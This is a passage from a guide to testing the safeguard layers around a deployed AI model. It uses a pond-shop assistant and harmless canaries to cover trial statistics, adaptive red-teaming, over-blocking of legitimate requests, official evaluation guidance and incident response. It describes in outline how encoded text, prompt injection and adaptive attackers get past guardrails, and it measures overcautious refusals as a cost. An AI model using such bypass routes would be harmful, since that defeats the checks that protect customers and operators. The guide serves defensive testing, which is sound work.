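The example uses one run per sentence. Several runs give a better estimate, but running 200 sentences five times each doesn't produce 1,000 independent results. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses generalised linear mixed models for this kind of data. These models separate the difficulty of an item from other variation, and in tests on 22 language models they often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods. For yes-or-no verdicts, mixed models usually work with odds, so a team that uses one should convert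 the result back to percentages before basing decisions on it.

Repeated runs also cost money, and many add nothing. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch proposes rerunning an item only until the estimate is precise or stable enough. A sentence that names herons may need only a few runs, while one about "the tall grey visitor" may need many.

### Text from the same run

Testers can save time by writing the repeated text themselves and placing it in the assistant's slot. This can reveal a software rule that exempts assistant text, since the rule depends on the label. But it may understate self-attribution bias in a model that judges its own output, because that bias is strongest on text the model has just produced.

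A team might use saved text to choose the score at which the check blocks, aiming to catch 95% of violations. Khullar and colleagues point out that if the model rates its own text more leniently, the same threshold will catch fewer in use.

The target model should therefore produce the repeated text during the test, in the same conversation format as the live pipeline. Some attempts will fail because the model refuses, corrects the sentence or leaves out the canary. Testers should record these separately. A refusal protects the customer but leaves the check untested, so counting it as a catch would overstate how well the check works.

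Leaving out the sentences that the model refused to repeat can also mislead. If they were the most obvious violations, the remaining ones are harder to detect, and the check will look worse on repeated text for a reason unrelated to trust. A fair comparison uses only sentences that the model repeated accurately in both the plain and encoded conditions, and reports how many were excluded.

### What a clean result is worth

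If the repaired pipeline passes 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A pipeline with failure rate p would pass all 300 trials with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. With no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

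The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Running 30 sentences ten times each also makes 300 trials, but if the check gives the same result for a sentence every time, the test has only 30 independent results and the bound is nearly 10%.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of case tested. Three hundred clean results with ROT-13 give no bound for Base64, and results from short messages give none for long ones. A 1% bound for each of the four conditions requires 300 trials per condition.

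Even a real failure rate of 1% may be too high for a payment, because someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For refunds, the shop should use the trials to check that nothing bypasses the fixed limit in its code.

### Adaptive testers

A fixed test set contains only the cases its writers thought of. An adaptive tester uses each result to choose the next attempt, and can keep working on a promising weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers got past 12 recent defences by adapting to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have rates near zero.

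This is also why the 1% bound doesn't apply to a determined attacker. The bound covers only messages drawn from the same pool as the test set, and the attacker is looking for messages outside that pool.

The pond shop can run an adaptive test with a canary by giving someone who didn't build the pipeline a fixed number of hours to get a heron into a reply or get a refund on the dummy order. One tester should work with the inventory and the logs, which makes faults quicker to find. Another should have only what a customer has, which gives a more realistic idea of how much effort an attack takes. The most useful results are the hours and attempts before the first success, because UK AISI's example safety case estimates how much effort an attacker needs as well as how often attacks succeed.

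Larger organisations can hold red-teaming competitions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran one with the security company Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such events as a distinctive way to assess security under pressure from attackers.

The team should add every success to the fixed set, in all four forms. The fixed set remains necessary because adaptive sessions are hard to compare. If a second tester finds nothing, the pipeline may have improved, or the tester may have been less lucky. Developers who keep tuning a pipeline on the same sentences will eventually fit it to those sentences, so the team should always withhold part of the set from them.

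### Measuring wrongly blocked requests

A pipeline that refuses every message would pass all the tests so far. Testers therefore also need legitimate requests, which should resemble the canary items as closely as possible. For each encoded sentence about herons, they can write one about carp with the same length and encoding. If the check blocks both, it is reacting to the encoding rather than to the forbidden subject.

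The set should also include ordinary uses of encoded text, because these pairs don't show how the pipeline treats real work. For the coding assistant, one example might be a programmer asking why a Base64 string fails to decode. The best source is past traffic, with private details removed and a person confirming that each request was legitimate.

Suppose the coding assistant blocks 12 of 200 such questions, or 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 10%. If only 1 request in 100 contains encoded text, these refusals make up 0.06% of all traffic, even though about 1 in 17 programmers who ask such a question get no answer. The team should therefore report the rate separately for each kind of request. Because hostile requests are rare, it should also use its real traffic to work out how many alarms will be false.

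The testers should also read the answers. A pipeline that removes unusual characters might alter the Base64 string before the target model receives it. The programmer then gets a confident explanation of the wrong string, and testers who only count blocked requests would record that as a success. They should also record a request that waits an hour for human review in its own category, because the pipeline has neither answered nor refused it.

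Repeated text should be tested the same way. When the programmer asks the assistant to repeat a corrected string exactly, an output filter may block it even though the input filter accepted the original. A legitimate user then doesn't receive a reply that the model has already generated.

### Official guidance

The four-condition test is an ordinary two-by-two experiment applied to guardrails, not an official standard. The closest official framework for deciding whether the results are good enough is UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025. It has five steps:

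1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards and describe how they will stay effective.
3. Gather evidence on individual safeguards and on all of them together, with outside testers or reviewers.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

UK AISI wrote these steps for companies that develop the most advanced models, but a pond shop can also use them. "No herons" is too vague a requirement for the first step. A better one is that a customer with no special access must not be able to get a refund above £50 unless the shop's records show a manager's approval. Testers can also use that wording to decide what counts as a failure.

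UK AISI's example safety case adds thresholds for deciding whether to deploy. The shop should choose its thresholds before testing, when nobody yet has a disappointing result to defend. It might accept a few replies about herons in a thousand attempts, but not a single refund on the dummy order.

General guidance on evaluation is more recent but fits this task less closely. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to set objectives, run evaluations and report results, and its intended readers include companies that deploy models made by others. It focuses on what models can do, but many of its practices also apply to robustness, according to a passage quoted by researchers at Princeton.

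NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, completed its guidance in July 2026. The guidance does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards, including automated tests of refusals, but it is useful for routine tasks such as keeping logs and finding bugs in the test itself.

Singapore's institute comes closer to addressing the problem of disagreeing layers, because it discusses testing the whole system instead of the model alone. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it recommends metrics that cover both the outcome and how the system reached it. Logging every layer's verdict covers both. A pipeline may withhold a heron reply only because the model happened to refuse, and an outcome score would not show that three checks had approved it.

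OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language models (Help Net Security, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*). The list can help a team decide which tests to write first.

### When to repeat the tests

A result applies to one combination of components. The team should repeat the tests after any of these changes:

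- **Target model.** A new model may read an encoding that the old one couldn't, or rephrase text that the old one copied exactly.
- **Guard model.** A better average score can conceal a loss on one encoding, so the team needs the results for each condition.
- **Prompt template.** New wording may move text into a different role or push the end of a message past the guard's limit.
- **Parser.** A new version may resolve a repeated field differently, so the tests should include refund requests as well as sentences.

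Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that model updates, prompt changes and agent reconfigurations should automatically trigger a predefined set of attacks. This is sensible because someone editing a template is unlikely to think of it as a security change. A short set can run after every edit and the full set before a release.

Running the old and new versions on the same items gives another paired comparison. If an update raises the catch rate from 90% to 92% but misses 10 sentences that the old version caught, those 10 need attention before the release.

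The shop should also run the set on a schedule, perhaps weekly, even when its own code hasn't changed, because a provider may update a model without notice and people may find new ways round safeguards. UK AISI lists such discoveries among the reasons to test again.

### When a failure appears in use

The live pipeline should keep the same log as the test copy, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept, because it will contain customers' messages. The shop can also send a few canaries through the live system each day. Ordinary software should mark them in a separate field that no model reads, so that staff can exclude them from the accounts and the models can't treat them differently. UK AISI's example safety case calls for a continuous signal of risk during deployment. Daily canaries are an easy way to provide one, but they detect only known failures.

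When a real failure appears, the order of work matters:

1. Limit the damage. The shop might switch off automatic refunds and leave the rest of the assistant running.
2. Save the logs and component versions before anyone changes the pipeline.
3. Reproduce the failure in the test copy with a canary in place of the real content.
4. Submit the canary in all four forms to find out whether the layer misread the text or trusted it wrongly.
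5. Search the logs for earlier cases with the same cause, including ones that nobody reported.
6. Repair the fault, add the case to the fixed set, and run the full set, including the legitimate requests.

Starting with the sixth step by banning the exact phrase that got through stops one message but leaves the cause in place. The original message then becomes useless for testing a proper repair, because the ban will catch it first.

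In NIST's announcement of his proof, Vassilev recommends giving priority to limiting the impact of an attack and recovering quickly, alongside constant testing and updates. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, since a daily cap on refunds limits the shop's losses even from a failure that no tester has found.

If the fault lies in a provider's model or a shared library, other companies probably have it too. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that a report name the system, give the time of the failure, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identify the policy it breaks. For a fault in a model's output, the report should also state how often it occurs on relevant prompts. The shop can take that figure from the four-condition results and use the canary to demonstrate the fault without sending anything dangerous.

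Outsiders may find a failure first, so they need a way to report it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI consider the bug bounties run by OpenAI and Anthropic a potentially useful model. A small business such as a pond shop doesn't need a bounty, but it does need an address that someone reads and a promise not to threaten customers who report the assistant's failures in good faith.
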